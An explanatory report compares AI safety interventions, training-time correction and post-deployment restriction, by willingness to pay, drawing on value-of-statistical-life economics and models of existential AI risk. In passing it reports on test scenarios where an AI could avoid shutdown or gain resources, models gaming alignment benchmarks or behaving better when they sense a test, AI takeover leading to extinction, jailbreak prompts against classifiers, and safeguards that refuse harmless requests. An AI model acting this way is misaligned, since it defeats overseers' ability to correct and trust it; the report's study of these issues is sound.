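# Comparing the value of different AI safety interventions by willingness to pay

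## What it means to put a price on a safety intervention

Willingness to pay is the most that a person, firm or government would give up for an improvement. Economists use it to compare goods that share no natural unit, such as cleaner air and a shorter commute, by giving each a value in money. The method can also apply to AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. A developer worried about a model can retrain it to behave differently, or leave it unchanged and limit what people may do with it. A regulator can require either, and a funder can pay for research on either. None of them can do everything, so they have to judge which option is worth more.

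AI safety interventions have no posted market price, and the work that values them is mostly theoretical. A dollar figure in this work may be an estimate from data, an assumption that an economist thought plausible, or an example that only shows how a calculation works, and you can't tell which from the figure alone.

### Willingness to pay, willingness to accept and cost

The standard definitions come from policy analysis. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), sets them out in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the manual its staff use to weigh regulations. Let U stand for the buyer's well-being, which economists call utility, and Y for the buyer's income. Willingness to pay is then the payment P that solves

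U(Y − P, with the intervention) = U(Y, without it).

On the right-hand side, the buyer keeps all the income and lives with the existing risk, while on the left the buyer has less money and less risk. P is the most the buyer would pay, and paying any less leaves the buyer better off. The actual price may be far lower than P.

Willingness to accept is the least someone would take as compensation for going without an improvement or bearing a harm. It is the payment A that solves

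U(Y + A, without the intervention) = U(Y, with it).

As EPA explains, willingness to pay takes well-being without the improvement as its reference point, while willingness to accept takes well-being with it. Both derive from measures that the economist John Hicks published in 1941. Which one fits depends partly on who holds which rights. If developers are free to release a risky model, the natural measure is willingness to pay, meaning what the public would pay to make the model safer. If the public has a right not to bear the risk, it is willingness to accept, meaning the payment people would accept to bear it.

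Economists generally expect the amount a person would pay to avoid a harm to be close to the compensation they would demand to accept it, provided the sums are small relative to their wealth and good substitutes exist. When the stakes are large, the two amounts can be far apart, because nobody can pay more than they have, but there is no upper limit on the compensation a person might demand, and for some harms no sum would be enough. A catastrophe caused by AI would involve large stakes and few substitutes, so the choice of measure could matter a good deal.

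Both figures are distinct from the intervention's cost, which is the value of what it uses up. EPA measures this as opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. If an engineer spends a month on a safety filter, the cost is the value of what they would otherwise have produced. Net benefit is willingness to pay for an intervention minus its cost. Safety budgets are a poor guide to what the measures are worth, because an expensive training run can turn out to be worth nothing and a cheap filter can prevent a large loss.

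Cost-effectiveness analysis divides an intervention's cost by its physical effect, giving, for example, dollars per percentage point of accident risk removed. It doesn't put a dollar value on the benefit, so it can identify the cheapest way to remove a percentage point of risk but not whether removing it is worth the money. EPA notes that the method gives no single measure of a policy's net effect and cannot compare a policy with doing nothing.

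All of these measures need a baseline, which EPA defines as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the policy. That is different from the world today. For AI, the baseline is rarely an unprotected model, because developers already do some safety training and filter some requests. The value of an added measure includes only what it changes beyond that.

### The value of a statistical life

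Some of the harms at issue are deaths. To count them in money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so that on average one fewer person dies. If each of them would pay $100 for the measure, the group would pay $10 million in total, which is the value of a statistical life. Each person has priced a slight change in risk rather than a life, which is why EPA tells its analysts to avoid the phrase "value of life".

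Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra wages that workers receive in more dangerous jobs, and from surveys about how people would trade income against risk. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) adjusts its estimate for changes in prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Agencies do not always apply such values. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that the EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone.

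The restriction to small risks matters when the method is applied to AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) multiplies a value of $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person. That is more than average yearly output per person in the United States, about $85,000. Jones points out that the payment can reasonably exceed one year's income because it protects perhaps 40 or more years of remaining life. But the multiplication assumes that the last dollar of the $100,000 is no harder to give up than the first.

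A rough calculation with Jones's own assumptions shows how much this matters. His model sets the value of a person's remaining life at about 180 times yearly consumption, which is $56,000, and it makes an extra dollar matter four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Let the person pay out of a single year's consumption, and ignore discounting. The share s of that consumption that the person would give up to remove a risk r then solves

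1/(1 − s) − 1 = 180 × r.

For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the payment is about $101, the same as simple multiplication gives. For a risk of 1%, it is about $36,000, while multiplication gives roughly $100,000. The $36,000 is an illustration and would rise if the person could spread the payment over many years. Still, a value that economists estimated from tiny risks is much less well supported at 1%, and even less so at the higher probabilities that some researchers assign to an AI catastrophe.

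Jones also distinguishes what people would pay to eliminate a risk from how much of the risk a given amount of spending removes. Even if people would pay a lot for safety, we can infer little about a particular safety programme until someone has estimated its effect. Jones introduces a separate measure of effectiveness before he considers how much a country should spend.

### Correction and restriction

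From here on, this report compares two kinds of intervention. Training-time correction is any change to data, objectives or training that alters a model's dispositions before release. Post-deployment restriction is any limit on who may use a released model, what they may use it for, or which actions it may take, and it leaves the model unchanged.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a simple example of correction. The method adds synthetic data to a model's training data so that the model has better tendencies before the usual safety training begins. It needs no new algorithm or model design. *Alignment Pretraining* says developers' willingness to adopt such a technique depends on how complex it is to implement and how much general capability the model loses, and it reports only a marginal effect on capability.

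Researchers call the capability lost to a safety intervention an alignment tax or safety tax. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training. If performance holds steady or improves, the tax is zero. Evidence on its size is mixed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. It lists later studies in which safety training disturbed a model's reasoning, and one in which safety training on shorter chains of reasoning gave a better trade-off. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable. That seems right for valuation too, because the loss depends on the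 method and the model, and a general allowance for it would be a guess.

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good example of restriction. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened each prompt before it reached the model. When they flagged a prompt, a weaker model answered it or the user got a refusal. These safeguards restricted access to the model's capabilities without removing them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public.

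The main loss from restricting a model is useful service. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a period offline, it added a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Several outside evaluators also could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. The safeguards took engineering effort too, and Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch as part of that work.

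A restriction can also apply to people instead of requests. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the US administration and expected to release it more widely within weeks. Until then, users without approval lost close to all of the service while approved customers lost none, which makes the loss harder to express as a single number.

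Economists have begun to formalize the distinction. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a human who wants an AI's action to match the circumstances, and an AI whose bias pulls its action away from that target. The human's loss grows with the square of the error. Training can reduce the bias, while a cap on permitted actions leaves the bias unchanged and rules out actions above a limit. Tightening the cap limits the damage a biased AI can do, but it also blocks high actions when the circumstances call for them, which corresponds to flagging a harmless coding request.

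### An accident that would cost $1 billion

Suppose a firm runs an AI system with a baseline 4% chance per year of causing an accident costing $1 billion. Correction would cut the chance to 1% and cost $18 million for the year, with no loss of capability. Restriction would cut the chance to 2% and cost $5 million, but it would also block services worth $5 million to the firm. These figures are invented for illustration.

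Assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes and treats a 4% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to losing $40 million for certain. Its willingness to pay for correction solves

Y − P − 1% × $1 billion = Y − 4% × $1 billion,

so P is $30 million. Restriction removes $20 million of expected loss and takes away $5 million of service, so the most the firm would pay to have it is $15 million. Income Y drops out of both calculations. For this buyer willingness to accept therefore equals willingness to pay, and the gap between them never arises.

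| | Correction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of accident (baseline 4%) | 1% | 2% |
| Expected loss avoided | $30 million | $20 million |
| Useful service given up | none | $5 million |
| Willingness to pay | $30 million | $15 million |
| Cost | $18 million | $5 million |
| Net benefit | $12 million | $10 million |
| Value per dollar spent | 1.67 | 3 |

Correction is worth twice as much as restriction by willingness to pay and slightly more by net benefit. Restriction is worth much more per dollar spent, and it is also more cost-effective, removing a percentage point of risk for $2.5 million compared with $6 million for correction. These figures are all correct, and measuring the two interventions further would not remove the difference in rankings. Calling one of them "more valuable" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it is worth more before costs,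 after costs, or per dollar.

If the firm can buy only one of the two and has money to spare, net benefit is the better guide. Choosing correction over restriction costs another $13 million and adds $15 million of value, a net gain of $2 million. The ratio doesn't show this gain because it doesn't measure scale. EPA likewise warns that two projects with equal benefit-cost ratios can differ enormously in size. The ratio becomes relevant when the firm has a better use for the extra $13 million, as it may under a fixed budget.

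Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on bookkeeping. The table subtracts the lost service from restriction's value, but an accountant could just as well add it to the cost. EPA allows analysts to enter a harmful side effect as a negative benefit, so long as net benefits come out the same. Here net benefits are $10 million either way, but counting the lost service as a cost lowers restriction's value per dollar from 3 to 2, which still leaves it ahead of correction. Had the lost service been worth $8 million, the choice of method would have decided the ranking, because restriction's ratio would have been 2.4 by the first method and 1.54 by the second, compared with 1.67 for correction.

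Net benefit is more robust in that respect but depends heavily on the inputs. Other things equal, correction has the larger net benefit only if the accident would cost more than $800 million. Between $600 million and $800 million, both measures are worth buying, but restriction is better. Between $500 million and $600 million, only restriction pays for itself. The baseline risk matters as much. If the yearly chance of an accident were already as low as 2%, a correction that reduced it to 1% would be worth $10 million, less than its $18 million cost. For a real AI system, nobody is likely to know the cost or probability of an accident precisely enough to be sure of these rankings.

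The example also makes assumptions about the buyer that better data on the interventions would not test. It sets no limit on the firm's budget, so spending a dollar on safety never means giving up something worth more than a dollar. The firm chooses one measure or the other, once, and cannot combine them, wait, or add a restriction later if the correction works less well than expected. The example also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and bears the whole $1 billion loss itself. A firm that dreaded a ruinous loss would typically pay more than $30 million for correction, and one that expected other people to bear most of the damage would pay less.

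## The price of a lower chance of catastrophe

A firm can value a lower chance of losing $1 billion by multiplying the loss by the reduction in probability. The deaths in a catastrophe that could kill everyone have no market price, so economists start from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses a $10 million value of a statistical life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over the two decades in which the risk might materialize, that is $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

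The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, so Jones needs to know how the risk changes with spending to derive a budget from it.

### How spending lowers the risk in Jones's model

The model has one representative person, who stands for the whole population. At the end of a first period, lasting perhaps ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk, and chooses x to maximize

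u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u is the well-being that comes from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the well-being from the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts the future. The person keeps spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds in expected survival. If s is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

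s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, all meant as lower bounds. Their product is 1.8%.

The full model replaces the first of these guesses with a function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

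The risk without any spending is δ₀. Only a fraction φ of it can be removed, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α by specifying what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. The baseline assumes that δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

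With these values, Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, rises to 23.2% if it is doubled, and falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It can also fall when spending is more effective, because removing the same risk takes less money. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending is 12.5%.

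Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the shares of runs are not probabilities that a given budget is right.

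The function and these results come from the March 2025 working paper. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat them, and the book chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. After doing this research, Jones took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter written by a friend of his.

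### A budget larger than the benefit

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the price that Jones starts from. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of the person's life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and subtracting the ten years that will have passed. A third of 1% of that is 0.4 years, so the person would be paying roughly four times what the reduction is worth.

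A simpler check gives the same result. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point. At $100,000 per percentage point, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, less than it costs.

The likely cause is that the risk function counts ten years of spending, while the cost side of the equation seems to include only one. If both sides count ten years, the first dollar spent under the baseline values buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Jones tabulates 11 variations on the baseline, and ten of them also give zero, although the one with more effective spending only just does. The exception, which gives some weight to future people, has a best budget of about 5% of GDP a year.

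A result from information security supports a similar conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 theorem by Gordon and Loeb to AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the optimal spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, because each further reduction costs more than the one before. The bound also holds for the exponential function in Jones's model. In that model, the loss that spending could remove is worth 60% of one year's GDP, so total spending should stay below about 22% of one year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for a decade.

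A large budget could still be justified, because the baseline risk of 1% is low by the standards of people in the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5% and everything else unchanged, the corrected calculation gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes roughly 2.4%. So Jones's conclusion may well be right, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than the baseline assumes. The mismatch does not affect the price of $100,000 per percentage point, which does not depend on the spending equation.

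### What a planner would give up to remove all the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would give up to eliminate the risk. They leave out the spending function.

Their scenarios branch at four points. With probability p₁, developers build transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. With probability p₂ it takes over the most important decisions, and with probability p₃ its goals then conflict with human flourishing and everyone dies at once. If its goals start out well aligned, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct them as circumstances change, and extinction follows later. The overall chance of doom is

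p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four components to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of these components and offer their own values only as illustrations.

To calculate willingness to pay, they begin at the moment of takeover. They compare the risky future with a safe one in which consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% if humans stay in charge. They discount future well-being at 0.2% to 5% a year. They prefer to set risk aversion at 1.5, where a higher number means that extra consumption loses value faster. At that level, with 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner would refuse the technology if the chance of immediate extinction exceeded 0.28%. For the price calculations they use a lower setting of 1, because above it the planner either rejects the technology or gives up almost everything to make it safe.

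At that lower setting, the share of consumption that the planner would give up to remove an immediate risk p works out as

1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ)),

where g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, a 10% risk gives 87.5% of consumption, every year, forever. Growiec and Prettner also try a 1% chance of immediate extinction combined with a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would then give up 25% of consumption in the same central case, and between 12% and 98% across all the growth and discount rates they consider. This is the basis for their statement that the planner would pay at least 10% a year even for very small risks. For the immediate 1% risk alone, the formula gives 19% in the central case and 11% at the lowest.

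These figures are higher than Jones's mainly because they are for removing the entire risk. Jones's 15.8% is a budget for removing a third of it, by means that become less effective as spending grows. The planner in these calculations faces no diminishing returns, and the payments last forever instead of ten years.

Full removal explains only part of the gap. In Jones's model, eliminating a 1% risk is worth about 1.2 years of consumption. Spread over all future years at a 3% discount rate, that comes to about 3.5% of consumption a year, still far below 19%. The rest of the gap comes from the value placed on survival. In Growiec and Prettner's central case, the future is worth about 690 years of today's consumption, partly because growth is so fast.

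The result also depends partly on where the paper's scale of well-being starts. The published percentages imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum (C), as if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. If they consumed only 100 times the minimum, the lowest figure for the pair of 1% risks would fall from 12% of consumption to 6%. That is still a large sum, but the "at least 10%" claim depends on an assumption about minimum consumption that is unrelated to AI.

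Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting in AI safety on a colossal scale. Their calculation shows that actual spending is far below what safety would be worth. But the world is underinvesting only if more spending would buy enough safety to justify its cost, and their model has no term for how much safety spending buys.

### The COVID-19 comparison

Jones supports the case for large budgets by pointing to the pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, similar spending might make sense.

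The comparison is weak evidence for a price. The 0.3% refers to the deaths that occurred despite the precautions, about 1.3 million. To calculate a price, we need to know how many deaths the lost output prevented. Four percent of GDP is around $3,400 per person, so Americans paid about $1.1 million for each life saved if the precautions prevented as many deaths as occurred, and about $11 million if they prevented a tenth as many. The pandemic is therefore compatible with almost any value of life that economists use.

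No one chose the 4% by weighing costs against benefits, either. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think the amount was optimal. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. That result relies on the same kind of estimate of the value of life, so it doesn't independently support that estimate.

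The economist Judith Chevalier raises a different problem in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones. She points out that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that lowers the risk of extinction from AI protects everyone on earth and can't keep the benefit for itself. The amount Americans gave up to save American lives may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would give up to save lives everywhere.

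Jones answers in the interview with Gilson that the exact amount matters less than the fact that large sums are easy to justify when the alternative is many deaths. This more modest claim seems right. The pandemic shows that a rich country can go without several percent of its output in an emergency, and the calculation from the value of a statistical life doesn't use the 4% figure anyway.

### From small personal risks to the death of everyone

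A more serious objection is that the $10 million figure is based on small personal risks, often a change of around 1 in 10,000 in the chance of dying in a given year. A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe is a hundred times larger, and the catastrophe would kill everyone together.

The size of the risk reduction is the easier problem to address. We can apply the earlier adjustment, which lowered $100,000 to about $36,000, or price a smaller reduction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

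Since such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. That is several times the usual increment, but much closer to it than 1% is. Across the US population, the package would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. They consider a 0.5-point cut in the chance of catastrophe more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

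Smaller cuts in risk do not address the fact that everyone would die at once. Multiplying one person's willingness to pay by the population treats extinction as exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that people behave as if the two were equally bad.

As a test, Chevalier looks at asteroids, where the US government has already paid to reduce a risk of extinction. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates the yearly chance of an impact fatal to all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million, guesses that US efforts have halved it, and puts their cost at a generous $3 billion. Over ten years, these figures imply that the government valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the comparable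 figure in Jones's calculation. This rough estimate counts a strike by a city-killing asteroid as if it would kill the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the usual figures.

A small budget doesn't prove that people place little value on avoiding extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. The budget may be small because voters are poor judges of tiny probabilities and because each country has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, whose risks are more disputed and whose development is more profitable. On this reading, asteroid budgets are more useful for predicting what governments will spend than for measuring how much their citizens value safety.

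Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner note that a population can make up for individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction. They cite work by Robson and Samuelson, who argue that evolution should have made people more averse to risks that affect everyone at once. But *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the prospect of extinction also makes people more impatient, which weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect. Adding up individual values is a reasonable convention for now, but the true figure could be well above or below that sum.

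### A price per percentage point

Each of these approaches gives a price for reducing the risk by one percentage point, or can be scaled up to give one. For the United States alone, with GDP at about $31 trillion a year, the prices are roughly as follows.

| Basis | Price of one percentage point | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | $34 trillion | Everyone dies; $10 million per life; no discounting |
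| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious inputs | $16 trillion | Five in nine people die; $11.8 million per life; 3% discount rate |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious inputs | $6.5 trillion | Five in nine people die; $7 million per life; 7% discount rate |
| Chevalier's asteroid estimate | $2.5 trillion | Past US spending reflects what safety is worth |

These prices apply best to small reductions in the chance of catastrophe, because someone who had already paid for a reduction of half a percentage point would value the next half less. The highest price is more than ten times the lowest, but even at the lowest, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $25 billion.

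None of them gives the number of points that a particular intervention would take off the chance of catastrophe. The equivalent figure does exist for car airbags. Platypus Economics estimates that they cost $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life saved, against a value of around $10 million per life. Road deaths happen every day, so researchers can count them, but nobody can count AI catastrophes with and without a given safety measure.

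Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This claim may be modest, but it applies to the package as a whole. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the costs, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1 points this money buys.

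Spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys and notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's function, however, more spending always lowers the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates how many percentage points a programme removes from the chance of catastrophe, though only within a scenario. In Gan's model, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, and the customers lose about two months of service. The chance of catastrophe falls to 14% if it starts at 25%, and to 51% if it starts at 75%. Both times the programme roughly halves the total hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened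 yet, added up over the period. But it removes 11 points in the first case and 24 in the second, so at a constant price per point the programme would be worth more than twice as much to someone who began with the higher estimate. Gan describes the results as depending on judgements about risk, not on estimated probabilities.

How many percentage points of risk a measure removes also depends on which other measures are in place. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered pathogens that either of two measures would halve. The first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points, and the second removes only 0.25.

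Now suppose that someone did know the effects, and that a training-time correction and a post-deployment restriction would each lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. In Jones's framework, the willingness to pay P for either one solves

u(y − P) + (1 − 0.9%) × βV = u(y) + (1 − 1%) × βV.

The equation includes the risk before and after a measure, but not how the measure changes it. If the person pays from one year's consumption, as in the $36,000 calculation, P is therefore about $8,500 for both measures. The starting risk doesn't affect P either, so a cut from 20% to 19.9% would also be worth about $8,500. One measure can be worth more than the other only if they differ in something else that people value, such as the useful service that a restriction takes away.

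So if measures differ only in how much risk they remove, ranking them by willingness to pay gives the same order as ranking them by points removed, whatever the value of a statistical life. That value matters when costs also differ. Suppose a correction removes 0.03 points for $500 billion and a restriction removes 0.02 points for $200 billion. At $34 trillion per point, the correction has the larger net benefit, $520 billion against $480 billion. At $16 trillion, only the restriction is worth its cost. At $6.5 trillion, neither is.

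## From a measured safety effect to a value in money

Safety tests measure the share of questions on which a model picks a harmful action, or the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. They don't measure how much an intervention lowers the chance of a catastrophe. To put a value on a test result, a buyer has to estimate how much harm the failure causes outside the test, and how much of that harm the intervention would prevent once people use the model.

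### The steps between a test and a price

The value of the harm avoided is a product of five factors:

H × s × c × k × T.

H is the expected harm per year at baseline, in dollars. For a catastrophe, H is the yearly chance in percentage points times a price per point. The fraction s is the share of that harm caused by the failure the intervention addresses. The fraction c is the proportional cut in that failure during tests, and k is the carry-over, the fraction of the cut that survives in real use. T is the number of years the effect lasts. Willingness to pay is the value of the harm avoided minus any loss of usefulness, and net benefit is willingness to pay minus the cost of the intervention.

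Because the value is the product of five factors, errors in the factors compound. A buyer who overestimates each one by 20% gets a value about 2.5 times the true value.

The effect has to be measured as a proportional cut in failures because test designers pick situations that tempt a model to misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 34% of these situations won't misbehave in 34% of ordinary tasks, so a drop of 25 percentage points in the test can't mean the same drop in use. The proportional cut, about three quarters, could carry over. The product still overstates the value if the remaining failures are worse on average than the ones prevented. For example, an intervention that prevents only minor failures could halve the number of failures but hardly reduce the harm.

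The firm with a 4% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident has an H of $40 million. Suppose half of this expected harm comes from the model acting against its developers' intentions and half from people misusing it. A training-time correction addresses the first half and a post-deployment restriction addresses the second, but the firm has time for only one before release. The firm will replace the model after two years, and would need to rebuild the restriction after 15 months. The figures are invented for illustration.

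| | Correction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year (H) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Share from the failure addressed (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Cut in tests (c) | 75% | 90% |
| Carry-over to real use (k) | 60% | 80% |
| Duration (T) | 2 years | 1.25 years |
| Harm avoided | $18 million | $18 million |
| Usefulness lost | $3 million | $6 million |
| Willingness to pay | $15 million | $12 million |
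| Cost | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net benefit | $12 million | $9 million |

The restriction does better in tests and its effect carries over better to real use, but that effect fades sooner, so restriction and correction prevent the same amount of harm. Correction is worth more because the firm gives up less of its useful service.

### What researchers measured for a correction

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a measured value for c and some evidence on k. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training material about AI. The comparison model learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. For the corrected model, the researchers added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well.

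They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option was attractive for an AI with almost any goal because it let the AI, for example, avoid a shutdown or gain resources. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios. The comparison model picked the misaligned option in 45% of those and the corrected model in 9%, though the corrected model might only have learned the answers. On the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI from the training data, instead of adding good examples, lowered the rate on the first set only to 31%.

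These rates describe models before post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. No developer would release a model without it, so valuation should start from a post-trained model. The researchers put all their models through the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the scenarios with matching documents, the comparison model then chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the corrected model 9%. This 74% reduction is close to the 75% in the example.

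The correction was also cheap at this scale. Each training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $60,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A developer might not need a full run. The researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout.

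The average score on seven tests of general capability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, but some individual scores fell further. On a test of common sense about physical objects, the model trained on the documents throughout fell from 66% to 55%, though its ability to follow instructions didn't change. The late versions lost six points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be chance. The monetary value of the losses depends on what customers use the model for, which the study doesn't cover.

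Capability tests can also miss side effects on a model's other values. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) compared the judgements of four language models before and after attempts to strengthen or weaken one value, such as security or the pursuit of pleasure. Other values changed too, and attempts with similar effects on the target value could change the others by different amounts. These differences were modest. In the tests that used only prompts, the paper's index of these side effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. The index counts welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a buyer can't yet subtract it from an intervention's value.

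There is much less evidence on carry-over. The scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* are single questions with two possible answers, and the models were too small for the long tasks with software tools that companies now give to AI agents. The effect survived some further training on harmless material, but the correction did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general. The effect may therefore not last two years if a firm keeps training its model after release.

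Larger models have the carry-over problem too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better then than at other times. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor. If this continues, the same test score will justify a lower k with each new model. The 60% in the example is a guess, and I know of no measurement that could replace it.

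### What classifiers block and what they cost

Developers have published more about the drawbacks of restrictions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers that screen both what users send and what the model writes back. Of 10,000 prompts generated to get past a Claude model's safety training, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The protected model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computation. For a firm that spends $10 million a year on running its model, the extra computation would cost about $2.4 million a year.

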